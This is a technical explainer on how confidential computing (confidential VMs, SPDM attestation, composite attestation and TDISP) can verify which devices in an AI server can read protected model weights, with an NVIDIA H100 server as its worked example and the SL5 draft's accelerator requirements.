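# Verifying which devices can access protected model weights in confidential AI computing

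## How model weights move through a confidential server

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that protect data while a computer is working on it. Older techniques protect data in storage, as disk encryption does, or on a network, as TLS does for web traffic. But a computer generally has to decrypt a file before using it in a calculation, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can then read the contents from memory. With confidential computing, the processor blocks the machine's operator from accessing part of its memory and can give outsiders cryptographic proof that it is doing so.

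AI companies want to use confidential computing to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the architecture can run the model without its owner's permission. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider these too immature for models of this size, so the weights have to be readable somewhere in the server while it answers queries. An AI server holds dozens of separate devices, many with their own firmware. Before releasing the key to a weight file, the model's owner needs to know which of these devices will be able to read the decrypted weights.

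### Memory that the host cannot read

Cloud companies divide physical servers into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server, can normally read everything inside these virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), the server's operator, operating system and hypervisor cannot read the memory or alter it without being detected. Intel sells this technology as TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP.

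*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes how the processor encrypts a confidential VM's memory. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key. An encryption circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The data are therefore plaintext (readable) inside the processor chip and ciphertext in the memory modules beside it, so an administrator who copies the modules' contents can't read them.

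Drives, network cards and accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the bulk of a model's arithmetic) use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write a server's memory without the processor copying the data. When a program loads a file, the drive writes the bytes straight to an address in memory. This saves a lot of processor time, but it also means that a drive with malicious firmware could try to read or write other addresses.

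A hardware unit called the IOMMU uses tables to decide which memory each device may reach by DMA. On an ordinary server the hypervisor fills in those tables, so the IOMMU protects well against a rogue drive but not against a rogue hypervisor, which could add an entry. Confidential VMs therefore need a rule that the hypervisor cannot change. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes such a rule in the Intel and AMD designs, where a device's request that passes the IOMMU can still reach only the pages of the VM's memory marked "shared". All other pages are private, and by default no device can access them.

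A VM must exchange data with devices to be useful. It usually does this through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory outside the protected region. Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer, so the VM puts only encrypted data there. The newer method is TDISP, a PCI Express protocol that lets the VM give one particular device access to its private memory.

### Proof at a distance

A customer who rents a confidential VM can't see any of this from outside. The customer gets only a login prompt, which a dishonest operator can produce on any machine. Attestation addresses this problem with a statement, signed by the hardware, about its identity, firmware and configuration, which a remote party can check.

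The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it computes hashes (short digital fingerprints), called measurements, of the firmware it loads and of its settings. On request, the chip signs these measurements with the burned-in key or one derived from it. The party at the other end, the verifier, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer to check that the signature came from a real chip. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that the manufacturer or owner publishes as acceptable.

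An operator could still cheat by recording a good report, loading bad firmware and then replaying the recording. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random value that the chip must include in what it signs. *EAT DA* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, reserves 64 bytes for the nonce in its format for reporting the devices attached to a confidential VM.

Internet engineers who work on attestation distinguish three roles. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the verdict. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an IETF draft, applies these terms to model weights. For an encrypted weight file, the relying party is typically a key broker, a service that releases a decryption key only when the evidence satisfies a policy.

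A match with the reference values shows that the firmware is a version someone has approved, but that version may have bugs. The verifier still depends on the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

### An example server

This section uses the example of a server with two processors, eight accelerators connected by switches, eight network cards, one programmable network card, eight drives and a management controller. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a machine of this kind, with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, although their set-up let them attach only one GPU to a confidential VM.

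In the example, a single confidential VM runs on the processors and has exclusive control of all eight accelerators, an arrangement called device assignment. The switches carry traffic among the accelerators over fast links separate from the PCI Express connections that join most devices to the processors. The eight network cards link the accelerators to other servers. The programmable network card resembles a small computer, with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. The cloud operator uses it to connect the server to remote storage and outside networks. The drives keep a local copy of the encrypted weight file.

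The management controller is also a small computer, with its own memory and network port. Technicians use it to restart the machine, update firmware, read temperatures and operate the machine remotely as if they were at its keyboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it ordinarily offers "full system access to everything in the node".

### From the drive to the accelerator

The owner of the weights encrypts the file before it leaves the owner's premises and keeps the key elsewhere. Either a local drive or a network card then delivers the encrypted file by DMA into a bounce buffer in host memory, where the server's operator can copy it and learn roughly how large the model is.

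The VM copies the ciphertext into private memory. It then presents its attestation evidence, receives the key and decrypts the weights. This is the first point on the server where the weights are readable. They are plaintext inside the processor package, and the processor encrypts them with the VM's own memory key before writing them to the memory modules.

The weights next travel to the accelerators over PCI Express, which lies outside the protected region. Common bus analysers can record everything sent over this connection, so the VM encrypts the weights again with a session key that its driver has agreed with the accelerator over SPDM (the protocol by which a device also presents its certificates and measurements). The VM puts the encrypted weights in another bounce buffer. The accelerator fetches them by DMA, checks that nobody has altered or replayed them, and decrypts them into a protected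 region of its own memory.

The weights stay in the GPU's memory in plaintext while the model runs. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be readable in a GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. On current GPUs, that memory is in the same package as the computing chip, which makes it hard to tap. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so the weights' protection at this point depends partly on this packaging.

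Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between a confidential VM and an H100. In the channel that carries commands to the GPU's control processor, the contents were encrypted but most of the surrounding metadata was readable, so a hostile host could follow which calls were in progress and perhaps reorder or repeat them. In another channel, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, which reveals something about their size. Neither finding exposes the weights. However, programs ordinarily copy data, including weights, into a GPU through NVIDIA's CUDA software, and the researchers put question marks for both its confidentiality and integrity because the code is closed. The public evidence on how well this transfer protects weights is therefore largely NVIDIA's own description.

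A large model does not fit in one accelerator, so several accelerators each hold a slice and exchange data. While answering queries, they exchange mostly intermediate results, but software can also load weights into one accelerator and copy them to the others. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the mode that assigns eight GPUs to one confidential VM encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA presented the lack of encryption as a performance gain, and extended attestation to measure the four switches as well as the GPUs. The added attestation is a sensible compensation, but it does not prevent someone from reading the traffic with a probe on the wires.

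The Blackwell generation also encrypts these links, for up to eight GPUs. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection across a whole rack, so the protected system spans multiple machines.

This encryption appears to reduce performance only modestly. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a benchmark of one large model on Blackwell hardware, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent. NVIDIA was testing its own product, but an overhead of that size gives an operator little reason to leave the protection off.

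Two variations change which devices hold plaintext. With TDISP and link encryption on the PCI Express connection, the accelerator can read the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer, but the processors still decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The processor side then forwards ciphertext it cannot decrypt, and does not need to run in a protected environment. This would remove two processors, and all the software on them, as possible sources of a leak. The example server uses the two-stage route through a confidential VM, which is the one NVIDIA's documents describe.

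### Three roles

The trace sorts the devices into those that hold plaintext weights, those that carry only ciphertext, and those that are attached to the same machine but should never receive weights.

| Device | Number | Job | Weights should reach it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 | Run the confidential VM, decrypt and re-encrypt | Plaintext |
| Accelerators | 8 | Store the weights and compute with them | Plaintext |
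| Accelerator switches | Several | Carry traffic among the accelerators | Plaintext, unless the links encrypt end to end |
| Network cards | 8 | Link the accelerators to other servers | Ciphertext |
| Programmable network card | 1 | Remote storage and outside connections | Ciphertext |
| Drives | 8 | Keep the encrypted weight file | Ciphertext |
| Management controller | 1 | Maintenance by the operator's staff | Nothing |

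Whether switches handle the weights in plaintext depends on the hardware. On Hopper, they clearly do. On hardware with encrypted links, they do so only if they ever decrypt the data they forward, and a verifier who does not know whether they do should assume that they do.

How much a verifier needs to know about a device depends on its role. An accelerator with doctored firmware can leak the model. A drive with doctored firmware can delete the weight file, corrupt it or return an old version, but it cannot read a file for which it has no key. The management controller does not need the file in any form. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode block the controller from every path to customer data and leave it only general information about the health of the card. The controller can still cut the power, and Gu and colleagues list it among the routes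 an attacker may use to tamper with a GPU's configuration. An unlisted card plugged into a spare slot would belong in the same row of the table as the controller.

These roles depend on how the server is configured, not on the hardware itself. If the software in the VM writes a decrypted copy of the weights to a drive to speed up the next start, that drive holds plaintext from then on. A network card also handles plaintext if it may read accelerator memory directly and nothing encrypts the data first. In either case, the device moves to a different row of the table. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network and storage security among the things its design does not cover, and tells application developers to set up their own secure channels and confidential storage. Seventeen of the devices in the table therefore handle only ciphertext as long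 as software inside the VM ensures that the data is encrypted before it reaches them.

### Three claims

A verifier may want to establish that a device is genuine, that it can read the weights, or that no other device can read them. People confuse these claims, but they require quite different evidence.

Attestation was built to show that a device is genuine. A valid certificate, a fresh signature and matching measurements establish that the device is, for example, a real H100 with approved firmware.

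A genuine device may still be unable to read the weights. An accelerator may belong to a different customer's VM or may never have received a session key, and a drive may hold only ciphertext. To show that a device can read the weights, the verifier needs to know which VM controls it, whether that VM has decrypted the file, and whether the VM and the device share a key or a region of private memory.

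The claim that no other device can read the weights is the hardest to verify, because valid reports from some devices can't rule out the presence of others. Eight accelerators could each return a valid report while a ninth device reads the weights and reports nothing. The verifier could try to check every device attached to the machine, but the list of devices would come from the host, which the verifier does not trust.

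A verifier can establish which devices can access the weights without a complete inventory of the server's devices if the processor's default rule closes private pages to every device unless the VM itself makes an exception. The verifier still needs good evidence about the two processors that enforce this rule, the exceptions the VM has made, and the accelerators and switches that later hold the plaintext weights. The identity of the drives then hardly matters for secrecy.

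The processor can stop a device from taking private data, but it cannot stop the VM's own software from decrypting the weights and writing them to a shared page. Determining which devices can read the weights therefore requires judging the software too. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model owner to be able to audit the path of the weights inside the protected program. They also want all parties to be able to inspect the program's source code and confirm that the running binary came from it.

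### Who is asking

In most technical accounts, the verifier is the model owner, who has the most to lose if the weights leak. The owner distrusts the company that runs the server, including its administrators and hypervisor, and anyone who has compromised either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a firm that adapts a base model with its own data may also count as a model owner, so the concern extends beyond the few companies that train large models.

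A customer who sends prompts distrusts both the server's operator and the model owner, because the owner's software will handle the customer's data. The customer wants to protect the prompts rather than the weights, but both pass through the same processors and accelerators, and much of the evidence is the same. The infrastructure provider, in turn, has no reason to think that a tenant's software is harmless, according to NVIDIA's account of zero-trust design. The provider will therefore want to keep the power to reset, detach and update its devices, so a verifier has to draw conclusions about a machine that the provider can still change in these ways.

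An auditor hired by a lab to confirm that its weights are safe should not take the word of the lab or its cloud provider, even though both may be supplying the evidence. A regulator has reason to distrust the model owner most of all. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical check. Those rules concern computing power, not the custody of weights, but a regulator who asked a lab which devices can read its model would also start with only the lab's own answer.

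All four rely on the chip's manufacturer, because trust in every report depends on the manufacturer's keys. Cloud customers can usually accept this, but it may be the main objection for a government verifying a treaty when the racks hold the other side's chips.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) sets out the most demanding public requirements for such hardware. Its controls are for "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Its requirements for accelerators apply inside "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of a lab's network where systems have direct access to the weights.

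To establish its identity, each accelerator must be manufactured with a key and have key storage that the host cannot access. It must use this hardware to authenticate itself. Accelerators that work together must authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. For attestation, an accelerator must prove its identity and configuration to a remote party. It must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and record measurements as it starts so that someone can check them later.

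The isolation requirement is stricter than most current practice. The accelerator itself must block the host from the regions of accelerator memory that hold sensitive data, and no host privilege may override the block. Thiergart and colleagues state that NVIDIA's Blackwell does not meet this requirement because its memory isolation depends on the protected environment in the processor.

The draft also requires encryption on every link between accelerators, a requirement that Hopper's eight-GPU mode would not meet. When data crosses between accelerator and host, the accelerator must revoke the host's access to the memory before decrypting anything there, and must finish encrypting before restoring that access. The draft lists as an open question whether chips that meet all these requirements will be available in time.

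The draft's control on device authentication, IA-3, does not cover drives or network cards. NIST's text leaves a blank for the devices that must identify themselves before they connect, and Thiergart and colleagues fill it with only the AI accelerators inside Weight Enclaves. This is defensible because, in their architecture, the weights arrive encrypted and only the accelerator decrypts them. A network card or drive handles ciphertext, so its identity matters much less. NIST also allows organisations to narrow the control, because authenticating devices on a large scale is difficult.

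The argument is weaker for the example server, where the processors also hold plaintext and the network cards and drives are safe only as long as the VM's software encrypts everything it gives them. With IA-3, a verifier could confirm that the eight accelerators are genuine but would learn nothing about the other devices on the same bus. The draft is a partial overlay at version 0.1, limited to measures that labs must plan years ahead, and later versions may well add more measures. For now, it refers labs to existing national-security guidance for boot checks on components other than accelerators, and that guidance requires the checks only on components that support them.

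## Checking the identity and firmware of an accelerator

The accelerators in the example server hold plaintext weights for as long as the model runs. A verifier must check that each one is a real chip from the expected manufacturer, that its firmware is acceptable, and that the chip that produced the report is the one this confidential VM is using. SPDM provides evidence about the chip and its firmware. Linking that evidence to the VM takes more steps, which the published designs describe less fully.

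SPDM comes from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. Any manufacturer can use SPDM for accelerators or other devices. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1.

### The SPDM exchange

SPDM messages travel between a requester, here the accelerator's driver inside the confidential VM, and a responder, a small processor in the accelerator. They pass through the untrusted host. According to the IETF draft *EAT DA* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), SPDM relies on the host only to deliver the messages.

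The driver first requests the SPDM versions, optional features and algorithms that the device supports. Under DMTF's *DSP0274 1.4.0*, the current SPDM standard, two devices with different but compatible versions both use the lower one, without the newer features. These first messages are unsigned, so they prove nothing, and a hostile host could edit them to steer the two sides towards a weaker algorithm.

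Next, the driver requests the device's certificates. A device can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots, with the default chain in slot 0. Each chain runs from the manufacturer's root certificate down to a "leaf" certificate for the key that the device signs with. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and compares the root with a copy it already holds, since an impostor could forge a whole chain, including the root. Certificates are public and anyone could send a copy, so a valid chain shows that the manufacturer vouched for a particular key but not that the sender holds that key.

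The driver challenges the device by sending a 32-byte nonce. The device adds 32 random bytes of its own and signs a record of the messages exchanged. A valid signature shows that the responder has the matching private key and signed after the nonce arrived. If the record includes the negotiation, the signature also exposes any tampering with it, because the driver's record of those messages would differ from the device's.

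Finally, the driver requests measurements. SPDM allows up to 239 per device, each labelled by type, such as read-only startup code, updatable firmware, hardware settings or operating mode. The device signs a record of all the measurement requests and replies, again with a nonce, so the host cannot omit an unfavourable value or substitute an old one. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values. DMTF lets the verifier set its own policy for handling a mismatch.

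The SPDM commands for certificates, challenges and measurements matter most for checking a device, but they are optional. OpenPRoT, a project that specifies firmware for hardware roots of trust, lists four commands that the standard makes mandatory: three for negotiation and one for collecting a delayed reply. A device advertised as supporting SPDM may therefore not be able to attest.

### How an NVIDIA GPU gets its signing key

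NVIDIA builds this exchange into its GPUs but publishes little about the components that carry it out. Gu and colleagues pieced together the H100's design from NVIDIA's patents, the open-source parts of its software, conference talks and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. Three small processors inside the GPU do much of the security work.

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware for the GSP.
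- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and answers the driver's SPDM requests.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region of GPU memory and, on the best available evidence, produces the attestation report.

Some boards also have a separate Microchip security controller that starts before the FSP. Both this controller and permanent code in the FSP check the FSP's firmware. The driver then places the GSP's firmware in ordinary host memory and passes its location to the FSP. The FSP copies a small first program into the GPU and runs it only if NVIDIA's signature is valid. That program copies in and checks the much larger program that manages the GPU. The host can alter the files in its memory, but the altered files should fail the signature check.

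NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses at manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A GPU that starts with different firmware derives a different attestation key.

The sources disagree about which processor handles attestation. Speakers in a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference said it was the FSP, while the company's patents assign the job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can reach the identity key, but they also associate the identity certificate with the GSP's permanent startup code. They argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who has to trust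 the whole GPU anyway, but an auditor looking for flaws would still want to know which firmware can reach the key.

### What the H100 study measured

The researchers inferred how secure boot works from a recording of the driver's side of the startup sequence, and they used the certificates to check their interpretation. They could not observe the GSP's handover to SEC2, which takes place inside the chip, and they do not report trying to start a GPU with altered firmware.

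The researchers measured how well confidential mode hides the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures a device. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change these registers. The researchers' program read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
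|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |

This is good evidence that the block exists and covers nearly everything, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The researchers asked the company to explain what these locations are for and why managing the GPU requires them. The scan also could not distinguish a blocked register from an empty location, since either may return zero, and it did not test whether registers could be written to.

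Like the CUDA software, the GPU's firmware remained closed, so outsiders cannot readily check what NVIDIA's approved versions do.

### Reference values and revocation

To check an H100, the verifier assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver. It then uses NVIDIA's online status service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

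The revocation check matters because some of these certificates effectively never expire. In a sample result from Intel's Trust Authority, a service that verifies confidential VMs and their GPUs, the GPU's certificate chain is valid until the last day of the year 9999 (Intel, 2026). If someone stole a GPU's key, NVIDIA would therefore have to revoke the certificate. The status request has its own nonce, which stops a host from replaying an old response from when the certificate was still good.

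The verifier then reads the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching signed lists of reference values, called manifests, from NVIDIA. It checks the manifests' signatures, then compares the measurements with the reference values.

The attestation report determines which manifest the verifier downloads, so genuine but old firmware can match the manifest for its own version and pass. The verifier rejects such firmware only if NVIDIA has withdrawn that manifest or the verifier's policy specifies which versions are acceptable and excludes that one.

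A program inside the VM can make these checks, or the VM can send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which makes them and returns a signed result. Intel's service can also check GPU evidence with a locally deployed NVIDIA verifier, which makes it less dependent on NRAS being available. This verifier still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore both makes the chip and decides which firmware is good and which chips are revoked, no matter who runs the checks.

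### One nonce for the whole server

A server with eight accelerators produces at least nine reports, one for the confidential VM and one for each accelerator. If the verifier requested them separately, the reports could come from different machines or times. In composite attestation, the processor and every device respond to the same request, and software combines their reports into one signed package.

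Poirier and colleagues describe the procedure. The verifier sends a nonce to a program in the confidential VM called the lead attester. The lead attester passes the nonce to the processor platform and to every assigned device, collects their evidence, and signs the collection with its own key. The device reports go into a part of the package called the Device Assignment Token. Each device that supports SPDM has an entry with these fields:

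| Field | Contents | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Taken from the leaf certificate, for example maker, product and serial number | Find the right reference values |
| Profile | Identifier for the format of the entry | Read the entry correctly |
| Measurements | Up to 239 numbered values, each with a type and either a hash or the raw data | Compare with reference values |
| Measurement signature (optional) | Certificate slot, both nonces, the signed record, the hash algorithm and the signature | Confirm that the device reported these values recently |
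| Certificates | The chain in slot 0 and up to seven others | Trace the signing key to the manufacturer |
| Challenge (optional) | A signature over the challenge conversation, with the same supporting data | Confirm that the device holds its private key |
| Interface report (optional) | State of the device interface assigned to the VM under TDISP | Check how the device is attached |
| Negotiated state (optional) | The version, feature and algorithm messages | Look for weak choices |

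The format requires an entry to contain measurements or certificates, but it does not require both, and it does not require a signature from the device. Unsigned measurements with no certificates would therefore be a valid entry, but they would show only that software in the VM had recorded those values. Poirier and colleagues leave stricter rules to others. For an accelerator that will hold plaintext weights, a verifier should require signed measurements and a full certificate chain. The token can also list older devices that cannot attest, which supply little more than identification codes.

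The token's nonce can be 8 to 64 bytes long, but the nonce in an SPDM request is always 32 bytes. When the lengths differ, the verifier can check whether a device's signature is fresh only if it has the method the lead attester used to derive one nonce from the other.

The lead attester may also check the devices itself and report its conclusions in the same format. Poirier and colleagues acknowledge that the recipient may not always be able to tell these conclusions from raw evidence. If the report contains conclusions, the remote verifier is relying on the VM's software to have checked the devices properly, so the VM's own measurements become more important.

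Intel's service combines verdicts in a similar way. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, an early description by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, sets out the steps. Intel's client program in the VM obtains a nonce from Intel's service and gives it to the GPU driver, which includes it in the SPDM measurement request. The client then sends the resulting evidence to Intel's service, which checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NRAS, and places NVIDIA's signed verdict inside its own.

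Intel also lets customers attest a GPU without attesting the processor, but describes this as an incomplete solution. In that mode, Intel's client generates the nonce. A remote party that did not choose the nonce has less reason to believe that the report is new.

A combined verdict can also hide problems. In Intel's sample composite result, the GPUs pass, but the processor's trusted computing base has the status "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed against it. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, includes a sample that gives the favourable status "affirming" to both an outdated processor and the package as a whole. These samples are illustrations, not records of real machines, but an owner who reads only the overall status could release weights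 to a processor with known flaws.

### Which VM is using the accelerator?

A nonce prevents an operator from replaying an old report, but a malicious host could still relay the nonce to a well-maintained GPU in another rack and return that GPU's genuine, fresh report. Intel allows for GPUs on a different server from the VM, so even a valid composite result does not show that the processor and the accelerator are in the same machine.

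The encrypted SPDM session between the driver and the GSP could protect the weights against a relay. If the device authenticates its side of the key agreement with a key from the certificate chain the verifier checked, only the attested chip can read what the driver sends. Nothing between the VM and the real GPU can then read the weights, wherever the GPU is, so the host gains nothing from a relay. However, Gu and colleagues describe the session and the attestation report separately and do not trace a signature connecting them, so a verifier should ask NVIDIA for evidence of this link.

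The remote verifier also needs to know that the GPU evidence came from the VM it is checking. Intel's TDX reserves 64 bytes in a VM's signed report for data that the VM supplies. The VM's software can fill that space with a nonce, a public key or a hash of a larger block of data, according to Kostal and colleagues. Including a hash of the GPU reports, or the public key that the lead attester signs with, would tie the reports to that VM. The verifier could then use the processor's measurements to identify the software that gathered the reports and decide whether to trust it.

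Kostal and colleagues' format for results has an optional field stating whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". Its value can be true, false or unknown. An owner should require "true" and find out what the verification service checked before giving that answer.

Another field records the purpose of each GPU report. A GPU can attest to the VM using it and, through a separate channel, to whoever manages the server. Both reports may be genuine, but the management report does not identify which VM controls the GPU. The purpose field lets the owner reject a report made for the wrong use.

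### What stops work before the check passes

The sources describe different points at which a failed check stops the process. In Gu and colleagues' account, the user can switch the GPU into a READY state after all the checks succeed. In Yeluri and colleagues' account, the key broker sends the decryption keys to the VM only after both the processor and the GPU have passed. Without the keys, the application exits. NVIDIA likewise says that attestation happens before a confidential workload receives any secrets.

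These accounts are compatible, because a server can have both barriers. Software inside the VM controls the READY setting, which determines whether the GPU is available for work, so a badly written or malicious VM could make the GPU available without checking it first. The key broker can run outside the server, under the control of the weights' owner, and a VM that skipped its checks would still lack the key. The owner should therefore rely on the broker and treat the READY setting as a safeguard against mistakes inside the VM.

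### One outdated accelerator among eight

Suppose a technician replaces the fifth accelerator in the example server with a card that has an older VBIOS than the rest. The VM's software collects all eight GPU reports and sends them to Intel's service, which accepts up to eight in one request.

The fifth accelerator passes most of the checks. It is a real NVIDIA chip with a valid certificate, and its signature and nonce are correct. Secure boot also passes, because NVIDIA signed the accelerator's old firmware when it was new. Whether the accelerator is accepted then depends on the manifest.

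If the firmware does not match an accepted manifest, the accelerator fails the check. Intel's documentation includes a sample in which one GPU passes and another fails its measurement comparison. The result for the group is false, and the entries for each GPU show where the problem is. The sample lists the same driver and VBIOS version numbers for both GPUs, so a policy that checked only version numbers would have accepted the GPU that failed.

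If the old firmware still has a valid manifest, the fifth accelerator may match it and the group may pass the check. To catch the old firmware, the owner's policy must list the accepted VBIOS versions. Intel provides an example of such a policy, which also specifies the GPU model and driver version. The safest policy checks both the measurements and the versions.

Kostal and colleagues recommend releasing secrets only if every component passes, so one old card can leave seven good accelerators idle. The reason for this restriction is that the VM controls all eight, and once it has the key, its software may send a slice of the model to any of them. The operator can update the fifth card or detach it from the VM, but the whole set then needs attesting again, because a result describes the server only at the moment the software collected the evidence.

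Old firmware can also limit which protections are available. The GPUs that Gu and colleagues tested had VBIOS version 96.00.61.00.01, which is too old for the Hopper mode that assigns several GPUs to one confidential VM. That mode requires at least version 96.00.BC.00.01, along with driver version 570 and CUDA 12.8.

The verifier should also count the reports. Intel's sample policies check every GPU in the result, but none checks how many there are. If the VM's software submitted seven good reports and left out the fifth GPU's, the result would still pass those policies. The owner's policy should require exactly eight entries, each with a different device identifier.

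Passing reports from all eight GPUs do not verify the switches between them. Intel's composite request covers only the processor and the GPUs. On a Hopper server, the switches carry plaintext, so the verifier also needs the switch reports that NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode provides, and should refuse to release the key if any of them fails. Blackwell encrypts the links, which makes a faulty switch less dangerous if the switch never holds the link encryption keys.

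Kostal and colleagues' draft does not fit this server well. It assumes that GPUs do not share the owner's secrets with each other and are not allowed to share confidential data over direct links. A model split across eight accelerators normally depends on those links. An owner could use the draft's format for reporting results, but would need a separate policy for the links and switches.

### Other accelerator makers

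*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) also describes this kind of attestation, in a prototype that the British AI chip maker Graphcore built with Microsoft. A separate security chip on the board generates a secret at the end of manufacturing and uses it to give the device a unique identity. The security chip issues reports about both the accelerator and the task running on it, which a remote party can check using Graphcore's certificates.

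Unlike NVIDIA's design, this one can work without a confidential VM, because the accelerator itself keeps the host out and decrypts the data. The accelerator's program also specifies all its data transfers in advance, so a verifier can learn more from a report about the task than from a report about firmware alone. Vaswani and colleagues measured a performance loss of less than 5 percent on a development board. But the prototype did not encrypt traffic between accelerators, and someone with physical access could attack the connection between the security chip and the accelerator. They wrote that the design needed significant work before production, so their paper is not evidence that customers can buy such a product in late 2026.

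For accelerators from AMD, Google, Amazon and others, a verifier has to consult the documentation for the particular accelerator model. SPDM would let any of these companies provide the same kind of evidence as NVIDIA. The verifier should look for a device key fixed at manufacture, a certificate chain, a way to check for revoked certificates, and signed reference values for each firmware version. Without reference values from the manufacturer, the verifier has nothing to compare the accelerator's signed measurements with.

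## Assigning a device to a confidential VM and blocking the others

A confidential VM may need to deny memory access even to a genuine accelerator with approved firmware. The accelerator may be in use by another customer, or the host may have arranged the server's addresses so that commands meant for it go to a different card. The host could also change the accelerator's settings after it has reported them. Before authorising a device, the VM therefore needs to inspect that particular device in a configuration the host can no longer change.

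TDISP provides a procedure for assigning a device to a confidential VM and blocking the others. PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains PCI Express, published it in 2022 after work by Intel, AMD and other hardware makers. It covers the device's side and the messages, and each processor maker builds the processor's side. Intel (2025) describes its version in the *TDX Connect Architecture Specification*, which it calls preliminary. AMD (2023) describes its version, SEV-TIO, in a white paper that it presents as a set of design goals. Both documents are better evidence of how the designs should work than of how finished products behave.

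TDISP assigns interfaces to VMs, and an interface can be just part of a card. Many cards can appear as several virtual devices to serve several VMs, and each virtual device can be a separate interface. In TDX Connect, the interfaces on a card share one SPDM session and one encrypted link to the processor, but each has its own state and can belong to only one VM at a time.

Two security managers carry out the procedure, one built into the device and one on the processor's side. On Intel processors, the second manager is the TDX module, the protected software that manages confidential VMs. On AMD processors, it is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The hypervisor starts most of the steps and carries the messages between the two managers. SPDM encrypts and authenticates those messages, so the hypervisor can delay them but cannot forge them.

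### The four states of an interface

| State | Who starts the change | Configuration | DMA to the VM's private memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host, when it sets up the interface or takes it back | The host can change it | Blocked |
| Locked | The host, in TDX Connect after a request from the VM | Frozen | Blocked |
| Running | The VM, once it has accepted the device | Frozen | Allowed |
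| Error | The device, when it detects a fault or a forbidden change | No longer trustworthy | Blocked |

The processor's security manager sends the commands to lock, start and stop an interface. The host and the VM can only request them.

An accelerator starts in the unlocked state, in which the VM can use it as an ordinary untrusted device through shared memory. Intel expects hosts to begin this way because a host may lack information about whether the VM's software supports TDISP. When that software detects that the accelerator supports TDISP, the VM sends the host a request to make the interface private.

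The host finishes configuring the interface and asks the security manager to lock it. The device checks that the configuration meets its security requirements before locking the interface. From then on, any setting that could affect the VM's data is either read-only or puts the interface into the error state if changed. AMD gives the example of the base address registers, which determine where a device's control registers appear in the server's address space. While the interface is locked, the accelerator cannot perform any DMA.

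The VM now examines the device's certificates, its signed measurements and an interface report, which describes how the host has set up this interface. The report lists the address ranges of the device's registers and the security attributes of each range, and the manufacturer can add device-specific information. A program controls a device by writing to those addresses, but the host decides where they lead. By comparing the report with the addresses it has received, the VM can find ranges that are out of order, have gaps between them or lead to another device. Without this check, the VM could send commands or data to a device it had never approved.

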